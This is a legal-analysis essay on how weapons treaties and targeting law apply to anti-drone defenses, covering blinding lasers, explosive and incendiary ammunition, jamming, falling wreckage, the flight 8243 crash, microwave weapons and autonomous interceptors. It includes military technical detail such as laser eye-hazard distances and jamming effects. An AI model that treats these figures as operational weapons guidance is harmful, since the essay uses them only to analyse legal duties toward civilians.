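Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. During the negotiations, the French delegation read "specifically" as "exclusively", the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans said the word already covered a weapon with several functions. The delegates wrote the American reading into the text at the ICRC's urging. Nobody proposed a limit on power or wavelength.

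Whether a laser is legal under Article 1 therefore depends on its purpose, not its power. Block-I, Iron Beam and DragonFire are all allowed because their designers built them to heat metal and plastic, and a 100-kilowatt laser would be far too expensive a way to blind soldiers. A weak laser in a rifle could be illegal if it was designed to blind, even though a laser ten thousand times as strong is allowed.

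The same article forbids parties to transfer blinding lasers to any state or non-state entity. Austria proposed the clause because it worried that a party might supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol. Ten delegations also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification, and the proposal was dropped. The transfer ban covers only lasers designed to blind, so it doesn't apply to anti-drone lasers. Hanwha, which makes Block-I, is in talks with possible buyers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and Protocol IV doesn't prohibit those sales.

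Article 4 of the protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes, which means that the person sees less at 20 feet than someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that the figure came from work on cataracts, which blur the whole image. A laser instead destroys patches of the retina. He recommended a purely functional test, but some delegations insisted on a number. Doswald-Beck reports that one of them said its weapons designers needed it. The threshold is high enough that a person who loses all sight in one eye to a laser but keeps good sight in the other does not count as permanently blind under the protocol.

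UNODA's table of parties to Protocol IV includes Britain and the United States. Israel accepted the protocol in 2000 with a declaration, which is available in the Dutch government's treaty database. The protocol has no article on scope only because the parallel talks on landmines broke down before negotiators could settle the wording. The negotiators agreed that the protocol should also apply in civil wars. Ireland went further and declared that any provisions that could apply in peacetime should apply at all times.

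### Incidental blinding and lasers that dazzle cameras

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment. In effect, the states accepted the oddity Overholt had complained about, that a soldier on a tank has less protection from a laser than a soldier beside it. The exemption also covers a defender who accidentally blinds someone while firing a laser at a drone, provided the defender has taken the precautions that Article 2 requires.

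The words about optical equipment caused most of the controversy. A few delegations added them during informal talks on the evening of October 3. Humanitarian groups protested that an army could now aim a laser at a soldier's gunsight and claim to be attacking the sight. In response, Doswald-Beck distinguishes cameras from binoculars. A camera shows its user a picture without passing light through to the eye, so a laser aimed at the camera is aimed at equipment. Binoculars pass the beam straight to the eye, so blinding the person who holds them is deliberate, and she thinks Article 3 can't excuse it.

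Her distinction suits drones very well. Besides the high-energy lasers, armies can use weak ones, called dazzlers, to overload a drone's camera. The light saturates the sensor and scatters in the lens, and the picture turns white. The pilot is watching a screen or wearing video goggles some kilometres away and comes to no harm. In 1995 the phrase about optical equipment looked like a loophole for weapons against soldiers. A lens with no eye behind it is a more innocent target, and using a laser against it falls comfortably within the article. (Dazzling has no effect on a drone that steers by satellite and doesn't look where it is going, like the basic Geran-2.)

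Bystanders are less safe than the pilot. Doswald-Beck observes that any laser that dazzles people at one distance will blind them at a shorter one. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that looking directly into even a weak beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail. A five-watt green dazzler whose beam widens by one metre per kilometre is hazardous to the naked eye out to roughly 500 metres, based on the usual safety limit of about 25 watts per square metre for a quarter-second glance.

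Engineers can't easily find a laser wavelength that dazzles drone cameras without endangering people's eyesight. By 1995, some armies had begun to buy "eye-safe" range-finders, which use infrared light that the front of the eye absorbs before it reaches the retina. But the sensor in an ordinary drone camera responds to much the same light that the eye focuses, so a beam that can't reach the retina won't dazzle the camera.

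A dazzler could also fail the design test if its maker meant it to blind soldiers as well as confuse drones. The hardware might look the same either way, so a reviewer would have to examine the requirement documents, the training manual and the sales literature. Norinco's leaflet would have been enough to show that its product failed the test.

### How far the danger to eyes reaches

Under Article 2, parties that use laser systems must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness, including training their forces. An earlier draft would have forbidden anyone to use a laser beam against eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers with range-finders would face war crimes charges over accidents. The German delegation replied that the victims were the real concern. The compromise places the duty on the state, but Doswald-Beck still infers from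 it that commanders may not order troops to blind enemy soldiers with lasers.

In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby expects anti-drone lasers to meet this duty without much difficulty, because they normally fire upward, where the beam is unlikely to hit anyone's eyes. He still wants reviewers to get a full technical description of the weapon and study test firings in all the conditions in which the army intends to use it: by day and night, in different weather, in simulated cities, and against hovering drones, fast drones and swarms. The review should then state where users must not fire.

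Boothby's worry about airliners beyond the target depends on whether the beam damages only the object the crew aims at or anything along its line within range. The range in his example, 4.3 kilometres (14,107 feet), is well below airliners' cruising height, but they pass through that height as they climb and descend. Iron Beam's planned range of about ten kilometres would come close to cruising height. Boothby bases the warnings he recommends on the Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law on newer military technologies. Under the manual, a state must also keep the danger to civil aviation under review and should restrict access to its airspace where safety requires.

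A laser can injure eyes beyond its destructive range, though. According to the American memorandum, the eye's lens concentrates visible and near-infrared light on the retina by a factor of about 100,000. Many high-energy lasers work at a wavelength near 1.07 micrometres, which the lens focuses but people can't see, so people exposed to the beam don't blink or look away.

A rough calculation shows how far the hazard extends when a beam misses its target or outlasts it. If a beam of power P spreads evenly over a circle of diameter D, the intensity is P divided by the circle's area. The hazard ends where that intensity falls to the safe exposure E, which happens at

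D = √(4P/(π·E))

The international laser-safety standard, IEC 60825-1, puts E at about 50 watts per square metre for exposures of ten seconds or more at this wavelength. For a 100-kilowatt laser, D is then about 50 metres. Suppose the beam leaves a mirror 30 centimetres wide and comes to a focus on a drone two kilometres away. Beyond the drone it widens again at the same rate, 15 centimetres per kilometre, and reaches 50 metres after about 336 kilometres. Other assumptions give shorter distances:

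| Laser, with the same mirror and focus | Safe exposure (W/m²) | Beam width where the hazard ends | Distance past the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW, long exposure | 50 | 50 m | 336 km |
| 100 kW, quarter of a second | 127 | 32 m | 211 km |
| 100 kW, wavelength beyond 1.4 micrometres, long exposure | 1,000 | 11 m | 75 km |
| 50 kW, as in the DragonFire demonstrator, long exposure | 50 | 36 m | 238 km |
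| 20 kW, as in Block-I, long exposure | 50 | 23 m | 150 km |

These figures are upper limits. They leave out haze and dust, which weaken a beam, especially close to the ground, and cockpit glass, which absorbs part of it. They also assume that the whole beam gets past the drone. Safety limits are commonly about a tenth of the exposure at which injury becomes likely, and Article 4 counts only severe damage to both eyes. With the danger threshold set at ten times the safety limit, the 100-kilowatt beam would be dangerous for about 106 kilometres past the drone. Even so, the eye hazard extends far beyond the few kilometres at which the weapon can destroy a target.

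The beam's angle reduces the danger more than haze does. A beam that climbs at 30 degrees reaches a height of 12 kilometres, above most airliners, after 24 kilometres. Firing at a drone 100 metres up and two kilometres away is more dangerous, because the beam climbs at only three degrees and stays below that height for about 180 kilometres. It puts at risk aircrew and anyone on a hillside or a tall building along its path, but poses little danger to people on flat ground below it. If the drone's skin were perfectly matt and scattered all the light evenly, the reflection would be hazardous only within about 25 metres. A flat, shiny panel could reflect a narrower beam farther.

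Boothby's remark about elevation therefore holds for people on the ground but understates the risk to pilots. Article 2 calls for fairly ordinary precautions. A crew can place the laser where low shots point out to sea or at an empty hill, block it from firing toward buildings, and link the fire control to air-traffic data so that the laser won't fire when an aircraft is behind the target. It can also set the beam to shut off as soon as the tracker loses the drone. A state can take these precautions and keep the weapon, but it would lose some shots, mostly at low drones, in cities that keep their airports open during a war. Ukraine would lose few because it has closed its skies to airliners since 2022.

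The duty may also extend to choosing a safer wavelength, but this is less clear. In the table, the hazard distance falls by more than three-quarters beyond 1.4 micrometres, and some delegates in 1995 considered eye-safe range-finders a good example of a practical measure. But high-power lasers at those wavelengths are less mature, and Article 2 requires only what is feasible, so the answer could change as the technology improves.

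Article 2 covers only permanent blindness, but a visible dazzler that disrupts a pilot's vision for ten seconds during a landing could kill everyone on board. The duty to prevent such deaths comes from AP I's general rules on care for civilians.

### Explosive bullets, cluster munitions and incendiaries

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the oldest of the other treaties, would ban the explosive shells that many anti-aircraft guns fire if it were read literally. Its parties renounced any projectile under 400 grams that is explosive or carries "fulminating or inflammable substances". A typical explosive shell from a 20-millimetre gun weighs about 100 grams. The German Gepard, which Ukraine uses against drones, fires 35-millimetre shells that weigh about 550 grams and are therefore not covered.

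The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration was meant to spare soldiers wounds worse than those needed to disable them, and it was written without aircraft in mind. In the First World War, British pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at German airships, although the declaration banned such bullets and bound both countries. In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules of air warfare which stated that tracer, incendiary and explosive projectiles were not prohibited "by or against aircraft", even for parties to the declaration. The draft never became a treaty, but air forces and air defenses have acted in line with it ever since.

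The ICRC's study of customary law now states the rule much more narrowly, as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. The declaration itself applies only in wars among its parties, and stops applying if a non-party joins the war. A gunner may therefore fire a small explosive shell at a drone. An infantryman may also fire explosive anti-drone cartridges at it from a rifle, but has to change ammunition before shooting at a person.

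The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is the only one of these treaties that explicitly exempts air defense. It bans munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2) excludes from the definition of a cluster munition any munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role" and any munition or submunition designed to produce electrical or electronic effects.

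Most anti-drone weapons don't need the exemption. Shells that burst in front of a drone and throw out a cloud of tungsten pellets release no explosive submunitions, so the ban doesn't apply to them. The exemption would matter for a missile that carries a dozen small explosive interceptors and releases them near incoming drones. A party to the convention could own that missile, but could not own one that releases explosive drones over a column of trucks unless the design met separate, strict conditions, including having fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms. This gives the defender a legal advantage, and a swarm carried by a missile is one of the few cases where it might matter.

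The exemption requires that a missile be designed "exclusively" for the permitted role, so a carrier missile designed for both purposes does not qualify. Because the test concerns design, a missile that qualifies would stay outside the definition even if its owner later fired it at the ground. The treaty also binds only its parties, which include Britain, Germany and Japan but not the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel or South Korea.

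CCW Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, had 117 parties in March 2025, by UNODA's count. It does not cover a laser that sets a drone on fire, because its definition of an incendiary weapon requires flame or heat from "a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target", and a laser delivers light. The protocol also excludes shells that combine an incendiary effect with penetration, blast or fragments, as long as the incendiary effect is designed for use against military objectives, such as aircraft, armored vehicles and installations, and not for burning people. Ordinary anti-aircraft shells with an incendiary filling are therefore outside the protocol.

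However, the protocol has no air defense exemption that would cover a purely incendiary interceptor. Some drones in Ukraine already drop thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, and an engineer could put the same charge on a drone that rams other drones. The protocol prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military objective "located within a concentration of civilians", and inhabited parts of cities count as concentrations. It is unclear whether this covers an attack on an enemy drone 500 metres above an apartment block. The drafters had bombs on ground targets in mind, and one can argue that a drone in flight is above the civilians rather than among them, but burning thermite would still fall on them. An army can avoid the argument by using an explosive charge instead, so the restriction does little to hinder the defender.

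### Whether the treaties spare air defense

The treaties tend to exempt anti-aircraft weapons. The 1987 INF Treaty is another example. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range until it ended in 2019, but exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects not on the surface of the earth. The cluster convention's exemption is worded similarly, and both are much narrower than the definition Russia would use to keep most existing weapons out of new rules on autonomy.

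Only those two provisions specifically protect defense. The rest protect the use of weapons against objects, by attackers as well as defenders. An attacker's fighter jet may fire the same explosive shells as the guns defending a city, and Protocol IV lets an invading tank crew dazzle the cameras of a defender's drones. The cluster convention's exclusion for electrical effects helps a defender who wants to scatter small devices that disable electronics, but it also leaves room for bombs that short-circuit a power station, the kind of place that air defenses protect, by releasing conductive fibers over it.

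These treaties probably restrict anti-drone weapons less than weapons used against people because they grew out of concern for human bodies. Their drafters considered what a weapon does to the people it hits, and did not have aircraft in mind, let alone drones. By contrast, the 1972 ABM Treaty was concerned with military stability, and in it the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately limited their missile defenses.

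## Jamming, falling wreckage and harm to bystanders

Treaties on particular weapons allow nearly all anti-drone guns, missiles and lasers, and none of those treaties mentions jammers. Targeting law restricts these defenses more because they can harm bystanders. A drone that a defender stops still falls, as do the shells and missiles that miss it, and any of them can land on people. A jammer also affects every receiver within its reach, including those of airliners and ships that have nothing to do with the war.

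The *Background paper on the legal aspects of electronic warfare*, from the University of Copenhagen, found practically no earlier academic work on the subject. Most of the legal debate therefore relies on the wording of AP I and on analogies with cyber operations rather than on court judgments.

### Whether jamming is an attack

In a jamming scenario that Nijs describes in Articles of War, the defending state, Alpha, jams satellite navigation over a wide area, expecting at least some of the attacking state Beta's drones to miss Alpha's headquarters. One hits an apartment building. A small error is enough to cause this. A drone that loses its signal five kilometres from the target and drifts two degrees off course misses by about 175 metres, which in a dense district means hitting a different building with the whole warhead.

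Alpha's duties depend on whether the jamming was an attack, meaning violence "against the adversary". If it was, Alpha had to obey the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) and the detailed precautions in Article 57(2). Otherwise, Alpha owed civilians only "constant care" under Article 57(1) and the feasible precautions of Article 58, neither of which limits how much harm is allowed.

Nijs takes his test of foreseeable harm from Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. The test covers harm caused by any method, whether to the target or to somebody nearby. Jamming explosive drones meets it, but jamming a television station doesn't, because nothing breaks.

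Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu take a similar approach in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024). Katariina Simonen, who teaches at Finland's National Defence University, does the same in *Targeting a Satellite* (2026). Simonen's examples are jamming that makes an aircraft collide and spoofing that runs a ship aground. Simonen accepts that most electronic warfare only disrupts equipment temporarily and so stays below the threshold.

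Boothby's exception for "parrying" covers interference that keeps an enemy weapon from its target without steering it anywhere in particular. He argues that a party that parries redirects violence the enemy began and doesn't aim force at a person or object of its own choosing. Nijs finds support for the same position in the commentary to Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual. The position has some common sense behind it, since the weapon is Beta's and Beta decided to send it over a city.

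Nijs replies that the definition of an attack doesn't require control over the point of impact. The drones belong to the adversary, and the harm is foreseeable. The case of guns supports him, because gunners who hit a drone over a street also interrupt violence that the enemy began and don't choose where the warhead lands, yet their fire is plainly an attack. If jamming were exempt, humanitarian law would oddly encourage commanders to avoid the proportionality rule by using a jammer, which lets the warhead come down intact, instead of a gun, which might have destroyed it in the air.

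The parrying view does keep the attacker responsible for more of the deaths. Because Nijs treats the jamming as a separate attack by Alpha, he concludes that Beta may leave the diverted drone's victims out of its own proportionality assessment, just as it may leave out people killed by falling wreckage when a gun shoots the drone down. If the jamming is not an attack, the explosion remains a physical effect of Beta's weapon, and it would be harder for Beta to leave the victims out.

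Nijs partly makes up for this with other duties. If Beta knows, or should know, that Alpha can jam its drones, it must expect less military advantage from the raid, so the law permits less civilian harm. Beta may also have to make the drones resistant to known forms of interference, for instance by adding a second navigation system, and check that resistance in the legal review. (Such backups also help the drones get past the defense, which is one of several ways jamming pushes designers toward autonomy.) If an army knows about the jamming and does nothing, its attacks may even be indiscriminate.

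### Diverting a drone and steering it

Because Alpha aimed at the drones and not the apartments, Nijs classifies the deaths as incidental harm, even if Alpha foresaw that some drones might hit homes.

AP I also bans indiscriminate attacks, which Article 51(4) divides into those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and those whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Nijs thinks the first two can be set aside because Alpha directed its jamming at Beta's drones. This reasoning is somewhat weak for a wide-area jammer, which fills a volume of sky with noise and affects every receiver there. It is "directed" at the drones mainly in the sense that its operator intends to affect them. A better reason to set the two categories aside is that most of the other receivers only stop working for a time, while the article concerns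 attacks that strike civilians and military objectives without distinction.

Simonen is more worried, and leaves open whether armies can ever use electronic warfare discriminately. She quotes the ICRC's commentary on AP I, which records experts' fear that jamming makes combat more indiscriminate. But those experts were considering the whole trend toward remote and automated weapons, so the passage only weakly supports treating every jammer as unlawful.

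Spoofing is different when the defender chooses the drone's destination. If Alpha fed Beta's drones a false position to send them into homes in Beta, it would plainly breach the principle of distinction. Boothby's argument wouldn't apply, because it covers only a defender who doesn't control where the drone lands. Steering the drones back to their launch site would be an attack on a military objective, and Alpha would have the usual duties toward civilians nearby. Steering them into an empty field is about the best result a defender can get.

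A spoofer may have only partial control over a drone. It might shift the drone's apparent position by a few kilometres and send it in a roughly predictable direction. An operator who knows that this direction leads to a suburb has foreseen the harm, even without choosing a particular house. If another setting would send the drone out to sea, the duty to choose the less harmful method favours that setting.

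### Choosing between a jammer, a gun and a laser

Suppose ten drones are heading for a headquarters in a dense district. All figures here are invented. Each drone that reaches the headquarters kills an average of 0.5 civilians in neighboring buildings. Each drone that the defenders stop kills an average of 0.4 civilians if they jam it over the district, 0.2 if they shoot it down with guns, 0.1 if they burn it with a laser, and 0.05 if they jam it earlier, over farmland.

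| Defense (invented figures) | Drones stopped | Civilian deaths the defense causes | Civilian deaths from drones that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Jamming over the district | 6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Guns | 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Laser on a clear night | 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Laser in fog | 2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Jamming over farmland | 6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

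A commander who has all of these would struggle to justify jamming over the district. The guns stop more drones and kill fewer people, so Nijs's reading of Article 57 would require the commander to use them. The laser is better still on a clear night. In fog it causes the fewest deaths of any active defense, but it lets eight drones through. That makes it no real substitute, and the commander needn't rely on it because the duty covers only feasible precautions. The location of the jamming matters as much as the choice of defense, because the jammer does worst over the district but beats the guns when its operators can switch it on earlier.

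Proportionality is harder to apply. Article 51(5)(b) counts the harm expected from the attack itself, so jamming over the district means weighing 2.4 civilian deaths against the advantage of sparing the headquarters six hits. Doing nothing counts as zero deaths by this measure, although it has the highest total in the table. A defender would want to subtract the three deaths that jamming prevents, for a net saving of 0.6, but the article's wording doesn't settle whether this is allowed.

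To protect a headquarters in the middle of a war, 2.4 expected deaths are probably not excessive under either method. The same number might well be excessive if the drones were heading for an empty supply truck. If they were heading for apartments, it would be absurd to ignore the lives saved, and a lawyer could count those lives by treating an end to the bombardment as a military advantage.

Nijs adds that a commander may not know whether the drones have backup navigation. He argues that this doubt makes the expected advantage less concrete, so the commander may accept less civilian harm. With jamming, though, the doubt also lowers the expected harm from diverted drones. If jamming has no effect on half the drones, the jammer stops three instead of six, but it also diverts only three into the district, and the deaths it causes fall from 2.4 to 1.2. The disruption to other people's receivers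 stays the same.

Under Boothby's view of parrying, the commander could jam over the district without having to meet the proportionality test, but would still have to take constant care and feasible precautions. Those duties are also reasons to use the guns, or to jam over farmland. The two views lead to different decisions mainly when jamming over the district is the only defense available and the expected harm to bystanders is excessive relative to what the jamming protects.

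### Wreckage and the people under it

Shooting down a drone is an attack, so the proportionality rule and Article 57 of AP I apply to harm from falling wreckage. These rules also protect the defender's own citizens, because Article 49(2) covers attacks "in whatever territory conducted" and AP I's definition of a civilian does not depend on nationality.

Article 58 adds duties specific to the side under attack. That side must keep military objectives out of crowded areas, try to move civilians away from such objectives, and take other necessary precautions for civilians under its control, such as sirens, shelters and instructions to keep away from windows. These precautions also make it easier for gun crews to legally justify firing over a street, because the expected harm is lower when residents are in their basements.

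Boothby's Lieber Institute article advises crews to choose the airspace in which they engage, and to some extent they can. A drone that is flying at 50 metres a second when it loses lift at an altitude of 500 metres falls for about ten seconds and lands up to 500 metres farther along its course. From 3,000 metres, it falls for about 25 seconds and can travel roughly 1.2 kilometres. Air resistance shortens these distances, but a drone with its wings intact may glide well beyond them. A crew that wants the wreckage to land in a harbor therefore has to hit the drone some way before it reaches the harbor.

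Defensive fire has caused serious harm in several places. In March 2018, falling debris killed an Egyptian man in Riyadh when Saudi forces intercepted missiles from Yemen. During Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, fragments gravely injured a seven-year-old girl in a Bedouin community in the Negev desert. In September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland, and something smashed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, though nobody inside was hurt. A Polish minister later said everything pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft.

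An earlier Polish case shows a limit of Article 58. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile. The victims were not under Ukraine's control, so Article 58 gave them no protection. The rules on attacks did protect them, at least in principle, because, as Simonen argues, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants covers the civilians of countries that are not at war.

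These cases don't show how often wreckage kills. Casualty counts from air raids seldom separate the victims of wreckage from those of warheads that reached their targets. Official statements are also unreliable, because blaming "falling debris" implies that the air defense worked. Russian governors routinely blame debris for fires at oil refineries after Ukrainian raids. Some of those fires may well have started that way, but direct drone hits are also a plausible cause.

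### The loss of flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 took off from Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, with 67 people on board. Ukrainian drones were reportedly attacking Grozny and Vladikavkaz that morning, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*. The timeline below comes from the preliminary report, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport's *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, with times in UTC:

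- 04:26: The crew report that they have lost both GPS receivers, and later ask to land with the help of a ground radio beacon.
- 04:53: They break off the first approach because it is unstable.
- 05:11: They give up the second attempt and turn back toward Baku.
- 05:13:31: The cockpit recorder picks up a bang. Within 23 seconds all three hydraulic systems have lost their pressure, and the flight controls stop working.
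- 05:13:56: The recorder picks up a second bang.
- 05:21:42: A coordinator in Rostov-on-Don contacts Grozny about "Carpet", the code name for closing the airspace.
- 06:27:58: The aircraft hits the ground near Aktau, in Kazakhstan.

The crew believed they had struck birds. They crossed the Caspian Sea steering with engine thrust alone, and 38 people died in the crash. Investigators found many holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, some rectangular.

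A year later the ministry reported that steel fragments from outside the aircraft had probably caused the damage. It described them as "consistent with fragments that may resemble warhead components", according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025). The experts found no traces of explosive and couldn't identify where the fragments came from. Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in May 2026.

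Russia has been more specific about the cause than the investigators. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones and that two Russian missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the airliner, possibly because they self-destructed, according to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025). Putin also blamed technical malfunctions in the air defenses. In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's ministry, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". By then Russia had ended its criminal case, which surprised Azerbaijan, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused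 Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

Neither account explains why the missiles flew toward an airliner. If the crew mistook it for a drone, the legal question is whether they did everything feasible to verify their target. If the missiles malfunctioned, nobody directed an attack at civilians, and the relevant issues are the legal review, maintenance and training.

The failure to close the airspace in time is a stronger complaint, because it doesn't depend on why the missiles went astray. The crew had reported losing GPS 47 minutes before the first bang, and controllers let them make two approaches to an airport in a region under drone attack. Grozny heard about the closure eight minutes after the bang. Aliyev said that Russia should have closed the airspace at once, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Under the Oslo Manual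 rules that Boothby cites, a state must inform the relevant foreign parties of imminent dangers to aviation in its airspace, and airliners are entitled to particular care. It remains uncertain who in the Russian air defense and air-traffic systems knew about the drones, and when. A working group in Kazakhstan is examining how the authorities and the airline assessed the risk.

The loss of GPS may also have added to the danger because airliners broadcast a position that they normally take from satellite navigation. The Aviation Safety Network notes that public tracking of flight 8243 stopped at 04:25, a minute before the crew reported the problem, and Grozny's controllers later said that they couldn't see the aircraft on their display. Military radars can detect an aircraft without such broadcasts, so their loss doesn't explain why missiles were fired. But a defender who jams satellite navigation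 may remove information that would help its own air-defense crews tell an airliner from a drone.

The preliminary report gives no cause for the loss of GPS. It recommends only that authorities and airlines assess the risks of flying to regions where aircraft lose the signal. TASS's *Kazakhstan advises assessing risks of flights* noted that the report gave no reason for this advice.

### Jamming that reaches other countries

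Aircraft and ships around the Baltic have recorded interference with satellite navigation almost daily since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, from Gdansk airport to the airspace of Estonia and Finland. Northern Norway has the same problem. Simonen connects Russia's increased activity there since late 2024 with Ukrainian drone raids on the Kola peninsula, where Russia keeps strategic weapons. She also discusses the journalist Linus Höller's suggestion that much of the Baltic interference is a side effect of Russian operations rather than a campaign against Russia's neighbors. If he is right, foreign pilots are bystanders affected by Russia's defense against drones.

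Most of this interference does no physical damage, so it isn't an attack and the proportionality rule doesn't cover it. Simonen argues that AP I still applies, because Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. Article 57(4) also requires reasonable precautions in operations at sea and in the air. A jammer's operators could meet these duties by cutting power when no drones are near, pointing the antenna away from flight paths, and warning pilots and ships.

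If a crash becomes foreseeable, the assessment must include the expected deaths. Losing GPS rarely brings down an airliner by itself. The crew of flight 8243 kept flying without it for 47 minutes, though they needed constant directions from the ground and "terrain, pull up" warnings sounded in the cockpit. A planner who jams near a busy airport in fog, where crews depend on satellite navigation to land, bears more responsibility than one who jams over open country.

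Hospitals and ambulances are a special case because the Geneva Conventions forbid interfering with medical work as well as attacking it. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Convention extends this ban to deliberately disrupting a military medical unit's communications. But Lawless and Nasu point out that hospitals send no distinctive signal and may not have their own frequency. A jammer crew can't identify a hospital from its transmissions, so it needs a list of medical sites and frequencies beforehand.

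The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Article 45 of its constitution requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid causing harmful interference to other members' radio services. Jammers work by causing interference, but Article 48 leaves members "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, which must observe the measures against harmful interference only "so far as possible". A state that jams drones near its border can invoke this exception, though its neighbor can answer that the army could have used less power, fewer frequencies or shorter bursts.

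In 2022 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board considered allegations that some states had invoked this exception to stop the agency from checking whether they were really using their satellite frequencies, or had invoked it for frequencies with no military use. The board found that invoking it just to block such a check was incompatible with the ITU's constitution. That ruling limits bad-faith claims but does little to restrain an army that really is jamming drones.

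Lawyers disagree about whether these rules bind two states at war with each other. The preamble to the ITU's constitution says its object is "facilitating peaceful relations", which suggests the treaty was meant for peacetime. But the UN's International Law Commission, in its 2011 articles on how armed conflict affects treaties, listed the founding treaties of international organisations among those that normally stay in force. The answer changes little between Russia and Ukraine, since each can rely on the military exception. Finland and Norway are not at war with Russia, so the constitution, including the military exception, applies between them and Russia either way.

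In March 2025 the heads of the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization jointly called on states to protect satellite navigation from harmful interference. They mentioned civil aircraft, ships, humanitarian vehicles and the telecommunication networks that rely on satellites for timing. The appeal created no new obligations, and the ITU cannot force a member to switch off a jammer.

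### Microwave weapons and civilian electronics

Simonen classes high-power microwave weapons with high-energy lasers as means designed to cause physical destruction, so using one is an attack and the full targeting rules apply. Boothby's argument about parrying fits these weapons poorly, because the defender aims force at the drone itself.

The weapon's wide beam is useful against a swarm but a problem in a city. A beam five degrees wide covers a circle about 87 metres across at one kilometre, and everything electronic inside it receives the pulse. That could include an ambulance helicopter, the controls of a crane or equipment on the top floor of a hospital. The field also extends well past the target. In open air its strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a weapon that produces 2,000 volts per metre at one kilometre (an invented figure) still produces 200 at ten. Manufacturers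 commonly test household electronics for immunity at three volts per metre. Passing that test doesn't show that a device would survive the weapon, though a field above the test level won't necessarily make it fail, because the test uses a continuous signal and the weapon may send pulses of less than a microsecond.

The proportionality rule covers damage to civilian objects, but some effects of a microwave pulse hardly look like damage. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought that a loss of function qualifies if restoring it requires replacing physical components. By that standard, burning out a router is damage, but making it restart is not. If a ventilator restarts at the wrong moment and the patient dies, the death counts even if the ventilator is undamaged.

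These weapons are probably not indiscriminate by nature, since a crew can aim the antenna and limit its power. Pointing it upward also reduces exposure on the ground, as it does with lasers. But a legal reviewer would need measurements of what the beam does to phones, cars, medical devices and aircraft, and firing tests against drones don't provide them. As an analogy, Simonen recommends earlier legal work on microwave weapons used against improvised bombs.

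A pulse may bring down several drones at once with their warheads intact, so the danger to people below resembles that from jamming. Where the wreckage lands should be easier to predict, though, because a drone whose electronics have failed can't fly on for kilometres in search of its target. A battery at a harbor mouth could fire out to sea, where the drones would fall into the water, while the same battery beside a hospital might have few directions in which it could lawfully fire.

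## Autonomous interceptors under the law as it stands

In a large raid, a crew may not have time to decide whether each object is an enemy drone. Officers can't make that decision in advance, although they can decide weeks ahead which way a battery may fire. Armies therefore want machines to make some of these identifications. Lawyers agree less about how far the law allows this than about how it applies to guns or lasers.

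### How many people a raid requires

A drone flying at 50 metres a second, about the speed of a Geran-2, covers three kilometres in 60 seconds. If a radar detects a raid at that distance and an operator needs five seconds to check each target and approve a shot, one operator can approve shots at 12 drones before they arrive. A raid of 100 drones then needs nine operators. At 150 metres a second, roughly the top speed reported for jet-powered Gerans, each operator has 20 seconds and can approve shots at four drones, so the same raid needs 25 operators.

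For drones that fly at speed v and come into view at range R, an operator who takes t seconds per decision can clear this many, rounded down:

R/(v·t)

The last column of the table accounts for the flight time of an interceptor drone that travels at 80 metres a second and must meet its target at least 500 metres out.

| Drone speed | Detection range | Time to arrival | Drones cleared per operator | Operators for 100 drones | Operators, allowing for interceptor flight |
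|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 3 km | 60 s | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 150 m/s | 3 km | 20 s | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 s | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| 150 m/s | 10 km | 67 s | 13 | 8 | 10 |

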